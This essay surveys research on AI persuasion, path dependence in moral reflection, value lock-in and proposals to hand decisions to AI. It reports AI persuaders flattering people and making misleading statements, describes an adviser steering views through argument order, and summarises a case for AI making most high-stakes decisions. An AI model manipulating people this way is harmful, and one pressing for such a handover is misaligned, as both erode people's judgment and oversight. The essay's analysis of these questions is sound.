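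The AI also struggled to defend some false answers. When the researchers told it to argue that the sourdough starter reached half its size on day five, it conceded in 54% of conversations. It had much less trouble with most falsehoods, and the newer model in the last experiment never conceded, though the researchers had by then dropped the sourdough question. AI persuaders also succeeded more often when they flattered people or made misleading statements. This correlation may partly arise because the AI flattered people who were already coming round, but the link with flattery remained when the researchers looked only at the AI's first message.

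*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes another quiz experiment. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved people's accuracy more than paid human persuaders did when it argued for correct answers, and reduced it more when it argued for incorrect ones. So a stronger persuader can make people better or worse informed, depending on which side it argues for.

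People may judge claims more accurately if they hear an AI argue each side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. After participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When participants instead questioned a single AI that argued for one of the answers, their accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

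This is evidence that opposing advocates can expose each other's errors. But after the debates, people were still only somewhat more accurate than a coin toss, and their starting score was low partly because the experiment deliberately included many people with false beliefs. Accuracy on related questions the debates had not covered rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

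The results were less encouraging when AI models judged the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. Christiano's defence relies on an AI to judge messages for its user, and that AI might add errors if it is weaker than the attacker's. Carro and colleagues also had judges discuss their answers in groups. In groups that weren't diverse, judges in the minority gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong, but the pattern reversed in diverse groups.

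### From facts and policies to philosophy

None of these experiments measured whether AI persuasion changes the philosophical views people eventually settle on. Jones and Carro's questions have known answers. The policy questions are closer to philosophical ones, because opinions about policy depend on values as well as facts. The studies described earlier also provide evidence that AI can shift people's judgments of wrongdoing and of trolley cases. So it would be surprising if AI could not change philosophical opinions.

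AI may have less of an advantage in philosophy if it persuades mainly through facts. The conspiracy believers studied by Costello and colleagues changed their views much less when the AI argued without evidence. Few checkable facts bear on a question such as whether a brief, pleasant life is worth creating. But an AI could produce examples, analogies and objections as quickly as it produces facts, and nobody has tested whether a large number of them would be as persuasive. Fact-checkers would also be of little use against an argument with no factual errors.

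Philosophy also lacks the feedback that helped people in Jones's experiments, so a philosopher who follows bad advice about digital minds may never learn that it was bad. In one experiment, an AI advised participants on four questions and then argued against an answer they had given correctly and confidently. When participants learned the right answer after each question, an AI that had always been wrong changed their minds only 21% of the time. Without this feedback, it changed their minds 48% of the time, no less often than an AI that had always been right.

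Good feedback created another risk. After participants had seen an AI give four right answers, it persuaded 67% of those who disagreed with it to accept a wrong one. A manipulator could exploit this by giving a voter excellent advice on medicine and tax for years before saying anything about ethics. The voter could check the earlier advice, but not the advice on ethics.

The effects fade, so one conversation seems unlikely to determine what people would believe after long reflection. This is less reassuring if the voter and many others like her talk to a persuasive AI the day before a referendum on erasing an early generation of companions.

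## How order, repetition and early commitments shape the endpoint

A conversation can change the voter's final view even if its effect fades, as long as, before fading, it changed how she responded to the next argument. Reflection is a series of steps. At each step, her present view *x* and the next input *a*, such as an argument or an experience, determine her new view *f*(*x*, *a*), where *f* describes how she reacts.

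A person's views converge if she would reach the same endpoint from any starting point and with the inputs in any order. They are path-dependent if the endpoint depends on which inputs she receives and in what order, as well as on where she starts. So even if philosophers agreed on how to idealise her, she might have more than one endpoint.

### Two arguments in two orders

On a scale from 0 to 1, 0 means that an AI companion's interests count for nothing, and 1 means that they count as much as a person's. The voter starts at 0.5. One argument supports a view of 0.7 and another supports 0.3. When she hears an argument for a view within 0.25 of her own, she moves halfway towards that view. She ignores arguments for views further away.

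If she hears the argument for 0.7 first, she moves to 0.6. The argument for 0.3 is now too far from her view to affect her. Each time she hears the first argument again, she moves half the remaining distance, to 0.65 and then 0.675, and she ends near 0.7. If she hears the argument for 0.3 first, she ends near 0.3 in the same way. Either way, she can truthfully say that she heard both sides and found one of them unconvincing.

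An AI adviser that chooses the order of the arguments therefore chooses her endpoint, without telling her anything false. It could also lead her to a view she would have ignored at first. An argument for 0.9 doesn't move someone at 0.5, but if she hears arguments for 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in that order, she moves to 0.6, 0.7 and then 0.8. Good teachers also start with what their students can accept, so leading someone by steps isn't always manipulative.

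If the adviser presents both of the original arguments together while she is still at 0.5, she takes both seriously and stays at 0.5, because they would move her equally in opposite directions. Presenting them together removes the effect of order, but someone still selected the two arguments. And if the argument for 0.7 is sound and the other is not, staying at 0.5 is a mistake.

How much the order matters depends on how she reacts. If she listened to arguments up to 0.35 away, hearing one argument would not make her ignore the other. If she kept alternating between them, her view would end up swinging between about 0.43 and 0.57, always closer to the argument she heard last. If she instead averaged her starting view with every argument she heard, she would reach 0.5 in either order. But repetition could mislead her if she counted the same argument each time she heard it. After ten hearings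 of the argument for 0.7 and one of the argument for 0.3, her average would be 0.65.

### Order effects among philosophers

Nobody follows rules this simple, but the order in which people consider cases does affect their moral judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, varied the order of cases such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer that person your own. The order influenced professional philosophers about as much as it influenced the two comparison groups.

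In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, the same researchers looked for conditions that would reduce the effect. They asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields to rate actions from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In one case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. People who saw this case first gave the action an average rating of 3.2. The average was 4.2 among people who had just considered stopping the boxcar by pushing a man in front of it or dropping him through a trapdoor.

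The order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When the diversion came first, 24% rated it the same as pushing the man, compared with 45% when it came second.

The researchers told half the participants to reflect carefully and consider variants of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said they already had stable opinions about them. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later studies have confirmed that philosophers are subject to order effects.

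Whether the order of cases also changes people's principles matters for the endpoint, because people carry those principles into later cases. In the 2012 study, order seemed to affect whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The share who endorsed it was 62% with one order and 46% with the other. The later study found no such difference among philosophers (59% and 62%), though very few of them took the version closest to the original.

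The paper did find that the choice of cases could change whether philosophers endorsed a principle. Among philosophers who had seen the trapdoor case, 32% said that harming one person to help several was morally better if done face to face, compared with 22% of those who had seen the pushing case instead.

Wording had an even larger effect. The researchers described a disaster expected to kill hundreds of people and offered a choice between saving some of them for certain and taking a gamble that might save everyone or no one. 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would die, compared with 32% when they were described by how many would be saved. Participants then saw a similar problem with the opposite wording, and their answers were less lopsided. This gives some support for showing people both descriptions, although the second answers still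 depended on what people had seen first.

These experiments measured ratings that people gave within minutes, so they don't show that philosophers would still differ after years of discussion. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they would not expect a leading expert on the trolley problem to treat the cases as equivalent when they appear in one order but different when they appear in the other. But they found no level of expertise that reduced the order effect.

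Surveys of the profession cover more questions but can't separate path dependence from unfinished debate. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 931 philosophers on 30 questions in 2009 and 1,785 philosophers on 100 questions in 2020 (*Philosophers on Philosophy: The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, 2023). Philosophers remain divided on many of these questions, including Newcomb's problem. They might converge if they had longer to discuss them, or they might never agree even after hearing every argument, like two voters who stay at 0.7 and 0.3. The 2020 survey also recorded how views had changed since 2009, but eleven years is a short time in disputes that have lasted for centuries. If more philosophers came to agree, the reason might be a better argument or that more of them had studied under the same teachers.

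### Fewer arguments in circulation

People influence what others in their society hear, and many now write with help from a few AI systems. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang et al., 2026) compared 1,039 short essays that people wrote for 195 New York Times debates with essays by five leading language models on the same questions. A main argument counted as unique if no other essay in the comparison made substantially the same one. Within a debate, 65.3% of the people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' when the researchers took one representative argument from each model.

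One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models produced the argument that people should keep up essential hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued this. Other writers said that hygiene standards differ between cultures, or that purification rituals are part of a search for the sacred.

When the researchers asked for varied essays, a typical model produced only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. Together, the five models produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that only one person had made. The missing arguments may matter most to deliberation, since readers are less likely to have seen them already.

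Training may make the narrowing worse. The researchers tested six automated evaluators, including two that other teams had trained on human preferences. All six tended to favour essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones. An AI company that trained its models with such evaluators would reward them for repeating popular arguments.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between AI and ordinary people, because the newspaper invited its writers and presumably wanted them to disagree. Some arguments may also be rare because they are bad. The researchers measured how varied the essays were, which may not match how varied anyone's opinions are.

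Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that extensive use of AI in writing led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question. They also had a language model revise essays that people had written in 2021, and it changed their meaning significantly even when told to correct only the grammar. Someone who asks only for grammar corrections may therefore publish a milder opinion than the one she holds. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI help made Indian participants' essays on topics such as food more like those of Americans.

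These studies provide fairly good evidence that AI narrows what people express, but much weaker evidence that it narrows what they think. Narrower expression could lead to narrower thinking, because people can't respond to arguments they never encounter. If the argument for 0.3 disappeared from public debate, every voter who started within 0.25 of 0.7 would end near 0.7, even though nobody had argued against the missing view.

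Some narrowing may be an improvement. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) simulated discussions in which members of like-minded groups reinforced each other's opinions and often ended up further from neutral than members of mixed groups. A language model told to be neutral pulled them back toward neutral. This helps a group that became extreme by repeating itself, but it harms one whose unpopular view is correct, such as the first opponents of slavery.

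### When AI learns from the people it advises

Developers train new models partly on what users write and prefer, and users learn from the models. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this can make a whole society confident in a false belief. In their mathematical model, many users estimate an unknown quantity from repeated, imperfect observations. An AI combines their estimates and tells everyone the result. Each user treats this result as independent information, although it includes her own estimate, so she counts her own evidence twice. The AI then learns from the users' new estimates, and the cycle repeats.

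The outcome depends on the product of the number of users, how much the AI trusts each user, and how much each user trusts the AI. Trust of 1 means taking a belief to be as reliable as its holder claims. With 100 users and trust of 0.2 in each direction, the product is 4, so each full cycle returns about four times as much confidence as went in. With trust of 0.05 in each direction, the product is 0.25, and the returned confidence shrinks towards zero over repeated cycles.

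The researchers prove that if the product is above 1, users never settle on the truth, however long they keep observing. New observations add confidence at a steady rate, but the cycle multiplies the confidence users already have, so early errors eventually outweigh everything they learn later. In the model, users never talk to each other and never realise that the AI is repeating their own views. The researchers add that trust may fall as groups grow, since a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a conversation with five friends. People who check facts, and AI systems that learn from sources other than their users, could also weaken the cycle.

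Voters have no such observations of how much a companion's interests count, so repetition could give them confidence with even less to correct it.

The researchers also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion taken from an online debate forum. In every round, the simulated people consulted an authority that had read and combined all their opinions. On all four topics, they converged near one end of the scale. When the topic was whether people would remember Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring from the US Supreme Court, their average opinion moved from about the middle of the scale to about 0.9. The neutral model in the previous simulation pulled groups towards the middle, so a shared adviser can reduce variety by moving opinions towards either the middle or an extreme. Both results come from language models playing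 people, and real people may be more stubborn.

The researchers analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year, and measured the variety of ideas in users' messages about morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version of a model replaced an older one. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other differences, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant.

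Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. People may have started using the new versions for different tasks. People can also ask about fewer topics without changing their minds about any of them. So the data fit the proposed cycle but don't establish it. AI companies could test it much better by randomly assigning users to different versions and tracking their views over time.

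### Making a view permanent

Path dependence does less damage while people can still change their views. The voter who ended near 0.7 may become more patient with the other side when she is older. Lock-in, a commitment or arrangement that makes a view very hard or impossible to correct later, removes that chance. She could lock in her own view by telling her AI to hide every argument for a lower figure and to ignore any later request to stop.

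MacAskill's Forethought essay describes a stronger version, in which people edit their own minds. A believer might choose to become unable to doubt his religion, and a party member might make his loyalty irrevocable to prove it is sincere. MacAskill thinks ordinary people might also face pressure to do this, for instance to show that they could never adopt a view their community finds abhorrent. He also points out that people would have no reason to undo some of these changes, such as one that makes them want both to obey a particular teacher and to keep wanting this.

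He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in" because people in power may be able to change course but never want to. He uses a definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which something becomes locked in when uncertainty about its long-run outcome drops sharply. By this definition, an event can count as lock-in even if society keeps changing afterwards.

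A commitment also doesn't need to be permanent at first. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". If they have a 90% chance of getting through each period, they have about a 35% chance of getting through ten, which together last 10,230 years. If their chance of failure also halves with every period, starting from 10%, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. These probabilities are invented, but they show how a temporary advantage could become permanent if each success secures a longer period or makes the next success more likely.

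Christiano doubts that bad ideas usually last, but he has called the ability to lock in a poor view one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment. He thinks the harm would come mainly from tools that make a passing error permanent. He is inclined to restrict some binding commitments, and admits that this is paternalistic.

MacAskill worries especially about dictators, partly because people who seize such power are more likely to be sadistic or narcissistic. Christiano thinks totalitarianism accounts for only a small part of the risk, and he isn't sure whether a totalitarian society would be better or worse in this respect than a global democracy. Millions of free citizens could each lock in their own views without anyone forcing them. MacAskill's concern could be justified even if very few of the people who lock in their views are dictators, because a dictator who did so could fix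 the direction of a whole civilisation.

Restricting every binding promise would go too far. A recovering gambler may reasonably tell his AI to block his access to casinos for a year, and he can still learn during that year whether it was a good idea. The voter's instruction is more dangerous because it hides the evidence that would show her she was wrong. A sensible rule might let people bind their actions for a limited time but prevent them from permanently limiting what they can learn or reconsider. Such a rule would be hard to enforce against anyone who could run an AI privately, and some religious communities would object to it.

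Delaying binding promises can also do harm. Christiano describes two people who would happily promise to treat each other with respect while neither knows which of them will become more powerful. Once they know, the stronger one may refuse. If a government banned binding promises until people had deliberated for longer, it might prevent agreements that could only be made early. Christiano is less worried about this than about persuasion, but he says he has no real solution. Rushing into a precise agreement would interfere with the deliberation he wants to protect.

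### Living with more than one endpoint

Path dependence isn't necessarily bad. Most people's values depend partly on which friends and books they met first, and few regret this. A reader of Dai's work suspected that people's moral development depends so much on chance and order that it makes no sense to ask what humanity would ultimately want. Another agreed that there is no uniquely correct answer, but thought people could still achieve an unimaginably good future. A moral realist will still say that if two paths lead to contradictory conclusions, at least one conclusion is wrong.

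Some early choices may also deserve to last. MacAskill suggests that if the United States led the way to superintelligence and built liberal values into the institutions that followed, the people who wrote its constitution would have influenced the very long-run future. A constitution that protected free debate and allowed amendments would preserve a way of changing people's minds and could leave their conclusions open.

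AI could also help by exploring many paths. One participant in the discussion of Dai's work said that path dependence is a problem in practice but not necessarily in principle, because people could map the possible courses of reflection and use each to inform the others. An AI might predict how the voter would respond to the two arguments in each order, then tell her that her confidence would end near 0.7 in one order and 0.3 in the other. She could then see that it depended on the accident of which argument she heard first, and might listen to the other side for longer. Ten arguments can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, but an AI could try a sample.

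She shouldn't treat the results as a vote. If the AI starts with three rewordings of the argument for 0.7 and one argument for 0.3 and shuffles them at random, three-quarters of the paths lead to 0.7 only because the AI included one argument three times. Its predictions also depend on an accurate model of how she thinks, and she might react differently once she knows them. Like the experiments on reflection that Carlsmith proposed for AI, the method can reveal that a conclusion is fragile but can't show which conclusion is right.

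People can also try to preserve variety. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that several specialised assistants may expose writers to more ideas than a single general one, though they could be more distracting. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that using several companies' models would help somewhat, but even five of them would leave out many of the arguments that only one person had thought of. A newspaper or parliament that wanted those arguments would still have to ask people who wrote without AI.

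New generations are another source of variety. MacAskill discusses the idea, associated with the physicist Max Planck, that science advances because people with older views die and others replace them. If moral progress works the same way, makers of digital minds could preserve it by leaving those minds some freedom to reach their own moral views.

Variety corrects mistakes only while groups keep listening to each other. MacAskill thinks that settlers might one day be able to defend whole star systems against any attacker indefinitely. Many views of digital minds could then survive side by side for as long as civilisation lasts. Settlements might still trade with neighbours they disagreed with, but one that had locked in a mistake might never hear the argument that would have corrected it.

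## Who should do the reflecting, and when

People could avoid irreversible mistakes by doing more of the thinking before anyone settles other stars or makes binding commitments. But someone has to protect them while they think, and someone has to act on the results. Researchers have proposed four main arrangements. Under delay, people wait until they are wiser to build powerful AI or make irreversible choices. Under separation, AI systems compete on people's behalf while the people deliberate in safety. Under division, everyone gets a share of the available resources and follows their own conclusions. Under handover, AI systems do both the reflecting and the deciding. A society could combine these, for example by pausing for twenty years and then dividing resources.

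### Waiting until people are wiser

Dai's preferred plan is a long pause in AI development, during which people would also try to raise human intelligence. Slowing the technology is the simplest way to address his worry that philosophy will fall behind it. Philosophers would have time to study what makes their methods reliable, and people would not face superhumanly persuasive AI until they had some defence against it.

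Advocates of the long reflection have also considered improving the people who reflect. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) cites a Global Priorities Institute description in which humanity reflects "perhaps with the aid of improved cognitive ability". But smarter people can also be better at defending their mistakes. Christiano points out that people who deliberate together have a motive to become smarter faster than the others so that they can manipulate them. He favors enhancing people's minds only very slowly. He trusts moral change that comes from people talking, gradually adjusting their norms and raising new generations.

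A pause also works only if rivals keep to it. To stop all competition, they would have to give up war and any economic development that could later put one of them ahead. Christiano doesn't dismiss this goal, but he thinks people need something to rely on in the meantime. Pausing only AI would demand less, but a country with the best AI would lose its lead while one with a large conventional army kept its advantage, so the two would probably disagree about the terms.

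Christiano guesses that each year of delay before people settle space loses about a billionth of the future's value, so a reflection lasting 10,000 years would lose about 0.001%. Even a tiny improvement in the endpoint would outweigh that loss. The danger during the wait matters far more than the delay itself. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that someone would break the pause with disastrous results, the chance of disaster would be about 10% over a century and nearly 100% over 10,000 years. A pause of a few decades is therefore much easier to defend than a reflection lasting millennia, unless humanity first reduces such risks to almost nothing, as Ord's strategy requires.

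The economist Robin Hanson rejects the whole proposal in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). According to a comment on *Robin Hanson on the long reflection*, he probably wouldn't deny that a long reflection would make the future better by present values, but has little interest in steering the future by those values. His book *The Age of Em* describes a world of computer emulations that would contain very little of what people now value, which the commenter says Hanson doesn't find undesirable. If this is right, Hanson and the proposal's supporters disagree about which endpoint is worth protecting, and someone who is content for humanity's successors to have alien values loses little if nobody reflects first.

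Critics who share the supporters' values can still doubt that the plan is practical, because people would have to behave very differently than they do now. People might also fail to end the reflection. One participant in a discussion of the idea thought permanent stagnation was unlikely but possible, since people strongly favour the status quo and prehistoric technology hardly changed for tens of thousands of years at a time.

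### Letting AI systems compete

Christiano's alternative lets competition continue but tries to keep it from shaping what people conclude. The competition he has in mind includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. These activities push people to adopt whichever ideologies spread best and to delegate to whichever AI is available first.

He explains the plan with two rivals, Alice and Bob. Without AI, they could compete now and deliberate later, but years of competing would change them both. With aligned AI, each can leave the competing to AI systems that earn money, fight if necessary and keep their owner safe. Because these systems do nearly all the work, Alice loses almost nothing by spending her days thinking about ethics. When she has a clearer idea of what she wants, she tells her AI how to use the influence it has gathered, and Bob does the same. Alice might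 decide that digital minds matter as much as people, and Bob that they don't matter at all, but if the plan has worked, neither will have reached that view because it helped them compete.

The plan requires AI that is loyal and good enough to keep up with other people's systems. An AI with its own aims would eventually compete with Alice as well as Bob. Her AI also needs to know what she wants. One commenter pointed out that she may have no definite wishes in a strange enough situation. Her AI would then have to ask her to deliberate about the competition, which the plan is meant to spare her.

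Alice and Bob can also still manipulate each other, because they have to talk to learn from each other. Christiano suggests that they could agree early to rules against manipulation, or deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time. If they separate, either may come back with hostile intentions. They could try to restore trust by sharing details of how they reached their views, but Christiano expects all this to be messy. One reader worried that small groups whose members trusted each other would keep making progress but could not share their insights with the rest of the world.

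Alice and Bob may also compete faster than they can negotiate, so that one becomes far more powerful before they have agreed how to treat each other. To prevent this, they could quickly make a minimal agreement not to find out who is winning until they have reached a better one. Christiano also describes a much stranger remedy, in which Alice wins and then simulates a world where Bob won, to see how he would have treated her. If Bob would have run a similar simulation had he won, Alice can't be sure whether she really won or is in his simulation, so she has a reason to be generous.

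Human deliberation is slow, and Christiano is unsure how much time people would have. He had pictured ten years or more, perhaps a generation, but when a reader pressed him, he said this might be unrealistic. His best guess, which he did not think very likely to be right, was that AI systems would quickly negotiate agreements to stop slow deliberators from falling far behind. People could then reach their conclusions over years or decades.

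### Whether competition keeps people honest

Christiano himself points out that protecting people from competition could also preserve their mistakes. For example, Alice may never bother to think about what to do with her resources, Bob's community may reason so badly that it reaches insane conclusions, and Charlie may be so careless that he eventually builds a misaligned AI. Today, people like these tend to lose influence to others who care more or think better, but under his plan they would keep it.

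Dai suspects this would happen to most people. He thinks modern standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or raise their living standards. Perhaps very few people know how to deliberate well without such pressure. He also thinks people argue partly to show that they are clever, loyal or rich, which helps them win jobs, allies and partners. If AI systems did the competing, people would lose some of these reasons for arguing, and it is hard to predict whether they would argue better, worse or not at all.

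Standards of reasoning can drift through social signalling, which he compares to fashion. They can also drift because new technology disrupts old habits without anyone intending it, as he thinks cable news and social media have done. He doesn't see what would reverse a bad drift if there were no competition.

Christiano replied that he and Dai differ mainly about how many people would go wrong. He said that violence and insecure property are essential to many of the scenarios where standards decline badly. His plan would give people security. He would also like to keep some safer forms of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live. A careful person could check herself by looking for choices that would have made her lose out in open competition, then asking whether she still endorses them. Dai asked what would make everyone else abandon bad ideas. Christiano's guesses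 about how much value would be lost, which were much lower than Dai's, assume that most people would eventually abandon them.

Neither of them has shown that competition corrects moral mistakes. Competition corrects factual mistakes when, for example, an army that is wrong about its missiles loses battles. But it can reward moral mistakes, because a company that wrongly believes its digital workers feel nothing can undercut a rival that pays for their comfort. Dai's argument is therefore a good reason to worry that people's factual reasoning would get worse if competition ended, but a weaker reason to worry about their ethics.

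### A share for everyone

Alice and Bob may still disagree about digital minds after they finish deliberating. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether the future could go well anyway. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, and compare reaching one to sailing to a small, distant island.

They don't expect most people to aim for an ideal future. People now agree that health and wealth are good, but these help with almost any goal, so people who want them may still have different ultimate goals. Like two people walking in different directions from the same spot, their views may be close now but end up far apart. If moral realism is true, the correct view may seem so alien that people who learn it refuse to act on it. If it is false, people have little reason to expect their reflections to lead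 to the same place. Even two people who care only about pleasure would have to agree on which of the vast number of experiences that computers could produce are best.

Trade could reduce the need for agreement. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar civilisation, while a minority wants as much total welfare as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, both groups get nearly everything they want without anyone changing their mind. Similarly, people who care little about digital minds might accept a small payment to treat them well.

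Trade achieves much less when both sides want as many resources as they can get. Two groups that want to fill the galaxies with worship of different gods have little to offer each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if 1% of people have altruistic preferences, altruists might make up 10% of those whose wants keep growing in proportion to their resources. Altruists could then start with about 10% of the disputed resources. But they might disagree among themselves about what is good, and the other 90% could belong to people who want galaxies as collector's items or as sites for shrines to themselves.

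Wealth alone may not make people more generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return.

Threats could undo the gains from trade. If Alice cares about digital minds and Bob doesn't, Bob can threaten to create millions of suffering minds unless she gives him some of her galaxies. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, the future may be worse than if they had never bargained. Suppose 1% of all resources went into carrying out such threats, and the resulting suffering counted 100 times as heavily as the happiness the same resources could have produced. That suffering would slightly outweigh all the good from the other 99%. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people should try hard to prevent threats, even if that means giving up a lot, but they are not sure that rival groups would accept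 a legal system that could prevent them.

One reason to bargain early, despite Christiano's worry about rushed agreements, is that people who are not yet rich may be satisfied with a comfortable life and leave most of space to others. Once they have that comfort, whatever they still want may be much harder to satisfy.

In an online discussion in early 2026, a commenter listed possible points of disagreement, one of which amounts to a more basic objection to division. If obedient superintelligence gave the average person godlike powers to reshape the universe and themselves, would there be a more than 25% chance that the universe would end up serving more or less random values, an outcome not very different from a takeover by misaligned AI? Division limits the damage when one person corrupts her own values, because she controls only her own share. It helps much less if most people corrupt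 theirs, especially if they all use similar AI advisers.

People also can't avoid every shared decision by dividing resources. The commenter's version lets them do what they like within their share, subject to some obvious limits. One obvious limit is a ban on torture. To apply it to digital minds, people have to agree on which of them can suffer, so Alice and Bob would still have to settle part of their dispute, or a majority would have to settle it for them.

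MacAskill doesn't claim that trade would make a near-best future likely. He once thought that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he puts it at 5–10%.

### Where people part

The same commenter asked MacAskill which of three positions was closest to his. The first is that even aligned AI has a real chance of leading people into moral catastrophe, so a sane world would pause for decades. On this view, no pause is coming, so people should make AI as good at philosophy as they can and hope that is enough. The second is that aligned AI won't corrupt anyone's values by accident and idealising subjectivism is probably right, so division and moral trade should lead to a near-best future. The third is that average people won't make the important decisions anyway, and humanity should hand the philosophical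 questions to AI systems at least as good as the best human philosophers.

People disagree about these positions partly because they make different predictions. For example, someone who thinks a pause is achievable has less reason to gamble on AI's philosophy. They also disagree about whether the conclusions humans would reach have special authority. Those who favour handover think they don't, so it doesn't matter to them if AI systems reach different conclusions. Carlsmith wants AI to reflect in ways that people would endorse, so he would see a difference as a possible failure.

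The commenter also asked whether handing an idealised form of human reflection to AI would turn out at least as well as leaving it to people. It would if advanced AI could perfectly simulate ideal human deliberation, and the objection that AI reasons in an alien way would then no longer apply. But someone would still have to decide what ideal deliberation is, and people who accept the same facts may have different ideas of what an ideal version of themselves would be like.

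When the commenter asked what he would do without a pause, Dai said that good strategic advice from AI might matter even more than good philosophy, because people are terrible at strategy. For example, someone could ask a trustworthy system how to spend $1 billion and which questions to ask next. He also said that AI might speed up philosophy and strategy more than science, because scientists have to wait for experimental results. This would ease his older worry that philosophy will fall behind, if the extra philosophy was any good. He said he wasn't sure what followed from this.

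### The case for handing over

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He says AI systems could be more virtuous than people, because developers can try to make them virtuous, whereas evolution did not select for virtue. They could also be more intelligent and decide faster, which would help if rapid technological progress forced many difficult choices in a short time. He thinks present systems are already nicer and more reflective than people. Such behavior is weak evidence of virtue, since developers train chatbots on the approval of users, who often like flattery.

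He wants AI that changes its values in response to good arguments rather than preserving the values of the early twenty-first century. He compares three worlds to show what is at stake. In the best, AI finds the right values and follows them. In the second, it follows a fair compromise among reasonable moral views. In the third, which he expects if people stay in charge, nobody guides the future by any moral view. He estimates that each world has less than 10% of the value of the one before it, so the third would have less than 1% of the value of the best, though these figures are guesses, like MacAskill's estimate.

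He would hand over only to AI systems that met several conditions. They should show no sign of scheming and be willing to revise their views, but have stable preferences that change only for good reasons. They should already have done well at running something less important, such as a company. Philosophers should judge them to be better at philosophy than the best humans. This last condition depends on the schemes for training and checking AI philosophers, which Bentham's Bulldog admits might not work.

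The handover might happen gradually. If digital minds gained the vote and came to outnumber people, they would make nearly all decisions, much as each new generation takes over from its parents. One reader objected that powerful owners could create huge numbers of digital minds that voted as the owners wished, or take control of whichever AI was in charge and capture every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog replied that AI controlled by corporations or states would presumably not be virtuous, so it would fail his tests. The reader answered that an owner could build a virtuous AI to win people's trust, then rewrite it. Tests before the handover can't rule this out, so people would also need a way to stop anyone from changing the AI later.

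He gives three answers to the complaint that handover takes away people's say. First, people could keep the solar system and a large share of other resources while AI decided how to use the rest of space. Second, if people stay in charge, they may deny a say to a vastly larger number of digital minds. Third, it may only matter how good the decisions are, not who makes them. Someone who thinks people have a right to govern themselves will reject the third answer, however well the AI governs.

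A more cautious proposal is for people to stay in charge and take AI's advice. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this would correct too little, because people would take the advice they found easiest to accept and keep the errors they were most reluctant to give up. He expects that most people would ignore an AI that told them wild animals' suffering was a moral emergency. He may well be right, but people would also resist the AI's mistaken advice. When people still reject a recommendation after hearing the reasons for it, either they are being stubborn or the AI is wrong, and we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

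He compares a human veto to letting a beginner veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion. The comparison holds if all errors are about equally serious. But suppose an AI makes the right decision 99% of the time, and people wrongly block 10% of its good decisions and rightly block half of its bad ones. For every 1,000 decisions, the veto blocks 99 good ones and five bad ones. The veto is still worthwhile if a bad decision does more than about 20 times as much harm as a good one does good. A mistaken decision about space could be permanent, unlike the loss of a chess game.

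### Compared with whom?

The commenter suggested that MacAskill might favour handover partly because he thinks Claude already has better philosophical reasoning and starting values than the US president, Elon Musk or the general public. The commenter personally agreed with Dai that a pause would be best. Bentham's Bulldog suspects that he would generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough to hold the office. Neither claim is based on a test, but it is reasonable to compare AI with the people who actually make decisions. Leaders are often busy, poorly informed about ethics and keen to stay in power, so doing better than them is a much lower standard than doing better than a community of excellent philosophers with a century to think.

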